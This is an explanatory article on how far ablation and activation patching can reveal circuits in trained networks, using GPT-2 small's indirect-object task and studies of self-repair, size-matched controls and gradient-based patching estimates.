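# Can ablation and activation patching on small trained networks show what a whole circuit does?

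## What is being claimed, and about which networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions. Researchers switch a part off (ablation), or replace what it produces on one input with what it produces on another (activation patching), and measure how the network's output changes. They use many such measurements to infer which parts work together as a circuit and what that circuit computes.

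The most studied example is a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and found that across 100,000 of them, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. If a researcher switches off one attention head, one of 144 units that move information around inside this model, and the model stops giving the right name, the researcher might write that the head belongs to a circuit which picks out the name that occurs only once. That claim is a theory about the circuit, and inferring it from the measured failure requires many further assumptions.

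Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name only when the usual heads are switched off. Switching off an important head may therefore reduce the model's performance only slightly.

How far such theories can be trusted also matters outside research, because developers have begun to try these methods on models that the public uses. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic describes experimenting with attribution graphs, which show which internal features feed into others on a given prompt, as part of the model's alignment assessment. A plausible but wrong account of a circuit would mislead such an assessment. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites several studies in which plausible explanations turned out not to match the model's internals.

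### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training stops. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and an input, so they change with the input. Ablation and patching overwrite activations without changing the weights. Training starts from random weights, and a seed determines which ones. Two training runs that differ only in seed can end up with quite different weights.

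The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Write $h_l$ for the stream at one token after layer $l$. Then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + f_l$$

where $a_l$ is the joint output of the layer's attention heads and $f_l$ is the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between tokens. At the end of the IOI sentence, for instance, a head can fetch something from the position of "Mary" and add it to the stream at the point where the model is about to predict the next word. An MLP layer works on each token separately, through a bank of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small stacks 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

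*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the heads within a layer act independently and their outputs add up. Researchers can therefore treat a head as a removable part, because removing its term does not affect the other heads in the same layer. It does change the residual stream that later layers use as input, so their computations change too, which causes much of the trouble with ablation.

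After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. A common measure on the IOI task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, a gap at which "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

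### Circuits, and four kinds of claim about them

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. The researcher proposes that the nodes and edges in the circuit account for one behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave this definition in *Zoom In*, in work on an image-recognition network. Their nodes were features, which are directions in a layer's activation space that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. Wang and colleagues use coarser nodes, whole attention heads at particular token positions, and the survey by Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, counts both usages as circuit research. Two papers can therefore present a circuit for the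 same behaviour but use different kinds of node. A subgraph can't run on its own, because the components in it still need input from the dropped ones, so the researcher must choose what the dropped components send.

Researchers make four kinds of claim in this area, and it is easy to slide from one to the next without noticing. For the IOI task they come out like this:

1. Effect claim: if head 9 in layer 9 sends the output what it would send for a sentence with three unrelated names, the logit difference falls sharply.
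2. Circuit claim: 26 attention heads, working together, account for most of GPT-2 small's success at putting "Mary" above "John".
3. Algorithm claim: those heads identify the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.
4. Generality claim: other language models complete such sentences in the same way.

Wang and colleagues argue for the effect, circuit and algorithm claims about GPT-2 small, and they report that their circuit fails the hardest of their own tests. Readers tend to supply the generality claim themselves.

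Ablation and patching measure effects directly, so a claim about an effect needs little more than a careful experiment to support it. The claim covers only the component, replacement and inputs that were tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the reported number as an average over a population of intervention tests, and that average may differ for another population. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who overwrites some activations in a chat model and thereby changes how often it refuses requests. This result shows that intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the point is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

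A circuit claim is about how parts act together, so a list of their separate effects is not enough to support one. *FlyHack* (2026) demonstrates this in models of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows the real animal's. It intervened on each of the 604 connections to measure its individual effect, then kept only the top-ranked connections, set the others to zero, and checked whether the model still responded as before to clips of moving gratings. Even when the connections were ranked by their true individual effects, a median of 320, more than half the wiring, had to be kept before the reduced model matched the full one on six of eight clips.

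Even when one set of components reproduces the behaviour, another set may too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, object to the habit of treating an extracted circuit as the mechanism behind the behaviour. They argue that the evidence does not settle whether it is, because the claim depends on which graph the researcher reports and how the researcher compares it with others.

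An algorithm claim is a claim that the circuit follows a short description written in human terms. Someone could know exactly which 26 heads matter for IOI without knowing what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount a case in which two research groups analysed the same network on the same algorithmic task, and each arrived at an explanation that appeared valid. The two mechanisms are inconsistent, so at least one group had the wrong algorithm.

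Olah and colleagues listed the claim that circuits exist separately from universality, the idea that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They labelled both claims speculative. Rai and colleagues point out that if circuits recur, findings from toy and small models could carry over to large models that nobody has examined. If circuits don't recur, researchers face a great deal of new work for each model and task.

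Equal accuracy is no sign of an equal circuit. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared five models that have GPT-2 small's architecture, share one training recipe and differ only in seed. All five get at least 98.9% of IOI prompts right. For each model the researchers looked for the smallest set of heads with a particular power: copy these heads' outputs at the last token from a run on another sentence, and the model favours the other sentence's answer more than 95% of the time. Some of the models needed two heads for this and some needed three. (These sets are far smaller than the 26-head circuit because the question is far narrower. It concerns only which heads carry the answer at the last token, and leaves out how the model worked the answer out.)

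### Two senses of "small"

A small network can be a tiny network trained on a tiny task, or a modest-sized language model trained on real text. The two support different kinds of evidence.

A toy task is small and fully specified, and researchers train a network on it from scratch. One study used recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. These networks had just six hidden units, and their task was to track whether the number of ones so far in a six-digit binary string was odd or even. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after the sum is divided by 113. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and, going by the sizes of its matrices, a little over 200,000 weights.

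GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights and was trained to predict the next word on web pages. It learned the IOI task as a by-product of that training, without being trained on the task specifically, and the same heads presumably serve many other behaviours. It is small only compared with later models such as GPT-3 (2020), which has 96 layers.

Counting weights does not separate the two senses. Sheng and Fu trained a transformer of about 416 million weights, more than three times the size of GPT-2 small, on a toy task made up of nine kinds of synthetic proof step. They wrote the proof rules themselves, so they knew beforehand which compound problems contain which simple ones, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge about web text.

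Toy networks are attractive because researchers can test them exhaustively. The modular-addition network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues tested it on every pair they had left out of training. In the six-unit networks, researchers can also list every intervention. Six units have 64 subsets, and He and colleagues copied each subset's activations from one run into another for all 512 combinations of starting strings and continuations, a total of 32,768 interventions per network.

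Such networks also take little compute to train, and the researchers trained 30 of them, all of which reached 100% accuracy. But the smallest set of units that carried the answer, by a 90% threshold, had two units in 10 of the networks, three in 19 and four in the remaining one. Neither sampling error nor an overlooked subset can explain that spread.

Elhage and colleagues had another reason to begin with very simple models, which were transformers of at most two layers without MLP layers. They hoped to find patterns that researchers could later look for in larger models. Experiments on the tiny models alone cannot show whether larger models contain the same patterns.

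GPT-2 small is closer to the models people use. Its weights are public, a single run takes very little compute, and every activation can be inspected. But there are too many possible prompts and interventions to test them all, so any measured effect is an estimate from a sample of prompts. He and colleagues could test every single head and every pair. For larger sets, they picked the 14 most influential heads and ran all 16,384 of their subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts, because the full set of 144 heads has about 2.2 × 10^43 subsets.

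## What ablation measures

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network twice on the same input. The first run is untouched and gives the score of interest, such as the logit difference on an IOI sentence. In the second run the researcher overwrites the component's output with a replacement value and lets every later layer compute from the altered residual stream. Write $A(x)$ for the component's output on input $x$, $M(x)$ for the network's output, $M_A(x,a)$ for the network's output when $a$ takes the place of $A(x)$, and $s$ for the score. The effect on that input is

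$$s(M_A(x,a)) - s(M(x))$$

and the researcher averages it over many inputs. Most of the difficulty in interpreting that average comes from the choice of $a$ and from what the later layers do with it.

### The replacement value

Researchers have mostly chosen among three replacements, and Li and Janson add a fourth in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. In the table, $X$ and $X'$ are independent random inputs, and $L$ measures how far the altered network's predictions are from the original network's.

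| Ablation | Replacement $a$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the component adds nothing to the stream? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | What happens if the component gives its average output whatever the input? |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | What happens if the component gives the output it would give for some unrelated input? |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M_A(X,a), M(X))]$ | How well can the network still do with the best single constant in the component's place? |

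Wang and colleagues point out that a component may add much the same vector on every input, and that later layers may rely on it. Zero ablation removes that vector too. They got noisy results from zero ablation on IOI and used mean ablation instead. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference inputs and removes what varies, so the choice of reference inputs determines what is removed. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so a mean over IOI sentences would preserve the information that some name is repeated. To remove this information, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each sentence template, which preserved the grammatical information.

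The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which head appears to matter. In an invented example, head P adds 2.0 to the score on every prompt, while head Q adds 1.0 on half the prompts and subtracts 1.0 on the other half. No later layer responds to either head. Zero ablation shifts the score by 2.0 for P and by 1.0 for Q, so P looks more important. Mean ablation replaces P's output with an identical value, so the score doesn't change. Q's average is zero, so mean ablation still shifts the score by 1.0 on each prompt, and Q looks like the only head that matters. Both rankings are valid, because the network may well need what P supplies even though only Q's output depends on the prompt.

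Li and Janson separate two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may carry information about some other input or may be inconsistent with the rest of the stream in a way that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the component's information matters.

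Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation never does more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Those three methods all use a replacement that is independent of the current input, so the expected loss under each is an average of the losses for fixed constants. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest member, and optimal ablation uses the constant with the smallest loss. Since that constant carries no information about the input either, any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. In practice, Li and Janson can only approximate the best constant, by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks.

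Each attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small was ablated in turn on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, so most of the damage measured with those three methods was extra damage.

The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, a form of patching between prompts that takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names and so changes little else. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Two careful researchers could therefore study the same heads on the same task and get noticeably different rankings.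 These figures don't establish which ranking is right, because counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth for importance.

### Small effects and self-repair

Ablation measures a component's total effect, including how later layers respond to the changed stream. The direct effect is only what the component's own term in the stream adds to the score, with every other term held at its original value. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate the direct effect by converting that one term into logits, without ablating anything.

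The two can differ a great deal. Suppose that head A supplies 2.0 of a 3.0 logit difference. When a researcher removes A, a later head B changes by 1.8 in the helpful direction, and the ablation shows a drop of only 0.2. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model to distinguish two arrangements that can hide a direct effect in this way. With invented numbers they look like this:

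| | Head A | Later head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Backup, A removed | 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Erasure, intact | 2.0 | −1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Erasure, A removed | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the backup arrangement, B contributes little until A is removed, then supplies most of what A supplied. Performance drops by 0.2 when only A is removed, by 0.3 when only B is removed, and by 2.3 when both are removed. A ranking by single ablations would put both heads near the bottom, with A below B. In the erasure arrangement, B cancels most of A's output in the intact network and has nothing to cancel once A is removed. A's net contribution to the intact network really is only 0.2, even though its output is large and B responds to it.

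Self-repair is the general name for such offsets. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change that the ablation produces in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Applied to the logit difference in the table, the formula gives −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8 for both arrangements. The number alone can't tell a researcher which one is at work.

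Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed anything. They had found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. When they knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then ranked the remaining heads by their direct influence on the answer after the knockout, and labelled the top eight backup name movers. Four of these had closely resembled name movers even before the knockout. The other four varied, and one seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were a result of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

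Dropout can't be the only cause of this compensation, because McGrath and colleagues found the same kind in a model trained without dropout. The model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had about 7 billion weights. They ran it on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total damage was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes that effect and may also break later layers that use the layer's output.

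McGrath and colleagues saw both arrangements from the table. In their worked cases, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which they called the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked next token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, together they restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. The mixture changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the response came from the MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it does little, and add that more important components may be more robust.

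Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and used ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, they ablated each head over a million tokens from the model's own training data. They ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was incomplete on average and varied erratically between tokens. For the same head, self-repair could offset almost none of the head's direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head.

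Part of the offset involves no other component at all. Before converting the stream into logits, a transformer divides it by a measure of its overall size (a step called LayerNorm). Taking out a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks everything less and the remaining logits rise. For a head with nothing downstream except this final step, Rushing and Nanda derive

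$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Take a right-token logit of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 (invented numbers again). The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the ablation shows a loss of 0.21. More than half of the head's effect has disappeared from the measurement because of a 2% change in scale.

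Zero ablation can be especially bad in this respect. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, only LayerNorm could respond to the ablation of a head. Zeroing one head's output there sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, across many layers and models, LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

Another part came from MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output and cancel less of it when that head is ablated. A few neurons accounted for much of this repair, but which ones depended on the prompt. For the head examined in Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda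 concluded that self-repair probably has no single clean explanation.

They are less worried about repair when looking for circuits than one might expect, because a researcher mostly needs to know whether a head matters. Heads differ so much in importance that an important one usually stands out even after repair hides a good part of its measured effect. This argument is reasonable for partial repair on ordinary text, but less reassuring on narrow tasks, where they accept that repair can be complete. The 5% drop after removing all three name movers is close to complete repair.

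### An offset that was there before the ablation

All of these studies deleted part of a model and then looked for what changed. A deletion compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on when another fails from one that was already opposing it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually. They argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is opposition already present in the intact model.

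The study used four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Each model had to answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the stated fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the study calls the core, accounted for between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict.

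Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m = (a(x)+a(x'))/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, every possible replacement value corresponds to a dose $\lambda$:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $0$ it has no true-or-false signal, and at $-1$ it has the partner's value. The familiar ablations also correspond to values of $\lambda$, but the researcher doesn't choose those values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = -3$ for the true statement, which is three times the signal for "false". It gives $\lambda = 3$ for the false statement, which triples the signal that was already there. So zero ablation of this neuron wouldn't remove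 the signal from either statement.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. (A direction here is a single neuron or a similarly fine unit, with a fixed vector that it adds to the stream.) A part that switches on after damage would stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise. A part that always cancels a fixed share of the signal would trace a straight line,

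$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

with a slope $\gamma$ that belongs to the intact model. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two slopes were negative, so those directions gave the verdict more support as the core's signal faded, and the paper calls them counterweights. The other 16 were positive and would add to the damage from an ablation. One neuron in Gemma, for example, went from a contribution of −2.1 in the normal model to +3.9 once the core's signal had been reversed far enough.

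The researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the response at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's range of response. The slope tended to be steeper when the direction's input weights lined up better with the core's output, and one can calculate that alignment from the weights alone. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This is consistent with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, since moving a neuron between two of its ordinary values doesn't necessarily shrink the stream the way a deletion does.

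The main evidence is limited to one task and one answer token. The 81 directions were candidates because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about a model's components in general. The response follows the line only between $-1$ and $1$ and levels off beyond that. Even inside that range, a good prediction at two intermediate doses shows that the response is smooth, but another smooth curve might fit just as well. The researchers also tried the method on IOI in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a line, all seven as counterweights, and three did not.

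If the account is right, the missing 1.8 in the worked example is closer to the erasure rows than to the backup rows. The 0.2 reading would then be a fair estimate of head A's net contribution in the intact network, but a poor guide to how much A writes into the stream or which later parts use it.

### Large effects and the size of the disturbance

A large effect may only show that the network is fragile at that point. Overwriting a component pushes the residual stream away from where it would have been, and in some places any push of that size may do damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) built a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They tested it on MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with blocks called Mamba mixers.

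Mean ablation of a block with output $x$ and average output $\bar{x}$ amounts to adding the vector $\bar{x} - x$ to the stream. The control added the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the disturbance had the same size and location but no relation to what the block computed. The accuracy under the shuffled ablation minus the accuracy under the real one is the part of the damage that depends on the block's content.

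In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points on 50,000 images, while shuffled versions of the same disturbance lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Without the shuffled comparison, as in an ordinary ablation study, that block would look like the most important in the model. Across all 12 blocks, the average difference between real and shuffled damage was within 0.05 percentage points of zero. Removing a block's own content did reliably more damage than the shuffled versions in only one block.

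The test can detect content when it is there. In DeiT-Small, a plain attention-based image classifier, real ablations lowered performance by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. But in that model's first layer, the shuffled ablation lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real one by only 1.4, probably because shuffling moves large values into entries that are normally small. To check whether this effect had distorted the MambaVision result, Kousar and Zia repeated the test on MambaVision by flipping the signs of random entries, which keeps each entry's magnitude in place. The result was similar.

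Removing any one of MambaVision's blocks does little damage, which leaves little room for a difference between removal and a shuffled disturbance. Removing all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when the researchers used one shuffle throughout each stage of the network so that the disturbances still reinforced one another. As a group, the blocks evidently compute something specific and useful that single ablations don't reveal.

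The control matches the size and place of a disturbance but not its direction, so a direction would count as content if later layers were unusually sensitive to it. Kousar and Zia applied the control to only five models, all image classifiers. This evidence does not show how many published head ablations in language models would pass such a test.

Passing it would still not reveal what the component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, illustrated this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, whose workings are fully known. Using a simulation accurate down to the single transistor, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the simulated machine could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting.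 Some of the remaining transistors, when removed, stopped only one game.

The transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, which one game happens to need at start-up and another doesn't. Lesion studies infer what a brain region does from what fails when it is damaged, and by that logic a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading", and the pattern would be unlikely to hold for other games. The label is wrong even though the simulation has no noise and the effect is large and confined to one behaviour.

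"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that its lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step, because there would have been only one function to break. A network trained only to add two numbers comes fairly close to that. Completing an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence is more like starting a game on the processor, because the model also has to keep track of grammar and word order. An attention head whose removal lowers the logit difference might be needed for any of these tasks.

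## What activation patching measures

Ablating an attention head removes everything the head supplies to the model, whether that is a name, a piece of grammar or a position in the sentence. Activation patching changes less because it uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher copies a component's activation from the run on one prompt into the run on the other, which should preserve whatever the two prompts have in common.

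*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, while copying them from an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language. A component that holds the landmark should matter in the first experiment but not in the second. Ablating that component would show only that it matters for something.

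A single measurement takes three forward passes, which are runs of the model from input to output:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its activations. The right answer is "Mary".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so the right answer is "John".
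3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean one and lets the later layers compute from it.

(Researchers who use the same swap to test a proposed algorithm call it an interchange intervention.) The logit difference, $\text{LD}$, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs. The patch's recovery is

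$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean run scores 3.0, the corrupted run −3.0 and the patched run 1.5. The recovery is (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75, so patching this one component closed three quarters of the gap between the two prompts' scores. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it restored the clean score. Values outside that range are possible.

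A recovery of 0.5 here doesn't necessarily mean that the patch restored information about the names. A patch that destroyed all of that information would leave the two logits about equal, and a logit difference of 0 gives a recovery of 0.5. The corrupted model strongly favours the wrong answer, so indiscriminate damage raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and suggest checking the two names' logits separately. A corrupted sentence with three unrelated names largely avoids the problem, because the logits for "Mary" and "John" start out close together.

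### Restoring a value and corrupting one

The patch above restores a clean value in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted value into a clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a component C combines them into the output.

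| Gate | Clean output | Corrupted output | Corrupted run, A restored | Clean run, A corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the AND gate, restoring A alone doesn't recover the output because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys it. Restoring one component at a time would therefore find only C, while corrupting one at a time would find all three. The OR gate reverses this, because restoring either A or B recovers the output, while corrupting just one does no damage as the other still has its clean value. In a transformer, something like an AND gate arises when a later head depends on an earlier one, and something like an OR gate when several heads do the same job.

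Even a sufficient component may be only a small part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", although the head and both input words remain corrupted, because the neuron's clean value includes the results of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head fails because "Peace" is still corrupted. So a recovery of 1 at a late component shows that the relevant information passes through it, but the model may have computed the answer well before that point.

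### Patching a single connection

An ordinary patch alters the input of every later component that uses the patched one. Path patching alters the input of only one. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can work out what a later component B would receive if only the earlier component A had run on the other prompt:

$$h_B' = h_B - A(x) + A(x')$$

Here $h_B$ is B's normal input, $x$ is the current prompt and $x'$ is the other one. B computes its output from $h_B'$ and passes that output to the rest of the network. Everything else between A and B keeps its original value, so any change in the score must come through the direct connection from A to B. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, credits this extension to Wang and colleagues' study of IOI and to a later paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

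Path patching can distinguish between explanations that fit the same ordinary patching results. Suppose patching A changes the output, and so does patching B. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B also receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it (as in one of the arrangements behind self-repair). Patching only the direct connection from A to the output has an effect in the second case and none in the first. The drawback is that there are many connections to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting the MLP layers.

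### Estimating patches from gradients

Each patch needs its own run, so researchers working on large models often estimate the effects instead. Write $s(a)$ for the score as a function of one component's activation $a$, and $\delta$ for the change that a patch would make to that activation. Attribution patching estimates the patch's effect as

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a s \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a s$ gives the rates at which the score changes for small changes in each entry of $a$. One backward pass, as used in training, computes these rates for every component at once.

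The estimate would be exact if that rate stayed constant all the way from the old activation to the new one. Take an activation that is a single number, with $s(a) = 0.5a + a^2$, and a patch that moves it from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. The real effect is 1.5. Most of the error usually comes from the second-order term

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score. In the example this term is 1.0, exactly the missing amount.

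Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with real patches in models of 124 million to 9 billion weights. They traced the main error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, which had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the network as a whole. Using this local curvature to correct the estimates for MLP neurons gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

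The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The last column adds the second-order term, computed in five steps from the old activation to the new one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 3.5% |
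| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on IOI in two of the three models. On Pythia-410M, the patch moves the activations so far that a single-step correction raises the error to 47.5%. On factual recall, the estimates are poor with or without the correction.

Even moderate average errors can change which components a researcher includes in a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small helps to detect that a name occurs twice. Activation patching ranked it 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have dropped it. Zhang and Wang recommend using the estimates as a first screen, then checking the doubtful ones. They flag an estimate when the second-order term is large relative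 to it. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 for that ratio flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

A component's direct contribution to the output takes even less computation to measure, but it can be a worse guide to the effect of patching that component. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two reward models of about 8 billion weights, which give each answer a single quality score. He patched attention and MLP layers between a preferred and a rejected answer, using about 695 pairs of answers per model. The average rank correlation between direct contributions and patching effects was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. This is a hard test because two whole answers differ in far more than one swapped name, but ranking the layers by direct contribution would not have helped predict their patching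 effects.

### What the two prompts share

If a component gives the same output on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, so the measured effect is zero however much the model depends on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that process who the person is but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country.

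*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that activation patching only partly measures. The paper studies small models of Python code with most weights forced to zero. In one task, the model has to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable name, depending on whether earlier code made that variable a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair define the variable differently but use the same name for it, and the name varies from pair to pair. Part of the circuit copies the name to the final token, and activation patching misses that part completely because the copied name is the same in both runs.

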